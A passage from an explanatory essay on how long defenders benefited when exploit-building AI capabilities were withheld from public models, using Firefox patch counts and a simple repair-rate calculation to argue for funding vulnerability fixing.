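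The case for withholding is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against confusing the two, and the critics' examples mostly concern finding flaws. Opus 4.6 almost never built the Firefox exploits, and GLM-5.2 failed every task in the second Anthropic test. So for about four months, an attacker who relied on downloadable models lacked an exploit-building capability that Glasswing's partners had.

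Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented. The single exploited CVE is consistent with defenders having stayed ahead, but attackers may have preferred older flaws they already knew how to use. Mozilla's 271 repairs are better evidence of a benefit, because they removed those flaws from the current version of Firefox before GLM-5.3 appeared. Flaws that Anthropic had reported but nobody had patched were still there for anyone with the new model to find.

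The number of flaws that defenders repair during a head start is roughly their monthly repair rate multiplied by its length in months. At 90 repairs a month, a four-month head start allows 360. Doubling either the rate or the length gives 720, but the length depends largely on rivals, whereas a company can raise the rate by paying for more people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic has moved in this direction, promising in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support steadily from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them, and to getting the repaired software to users.
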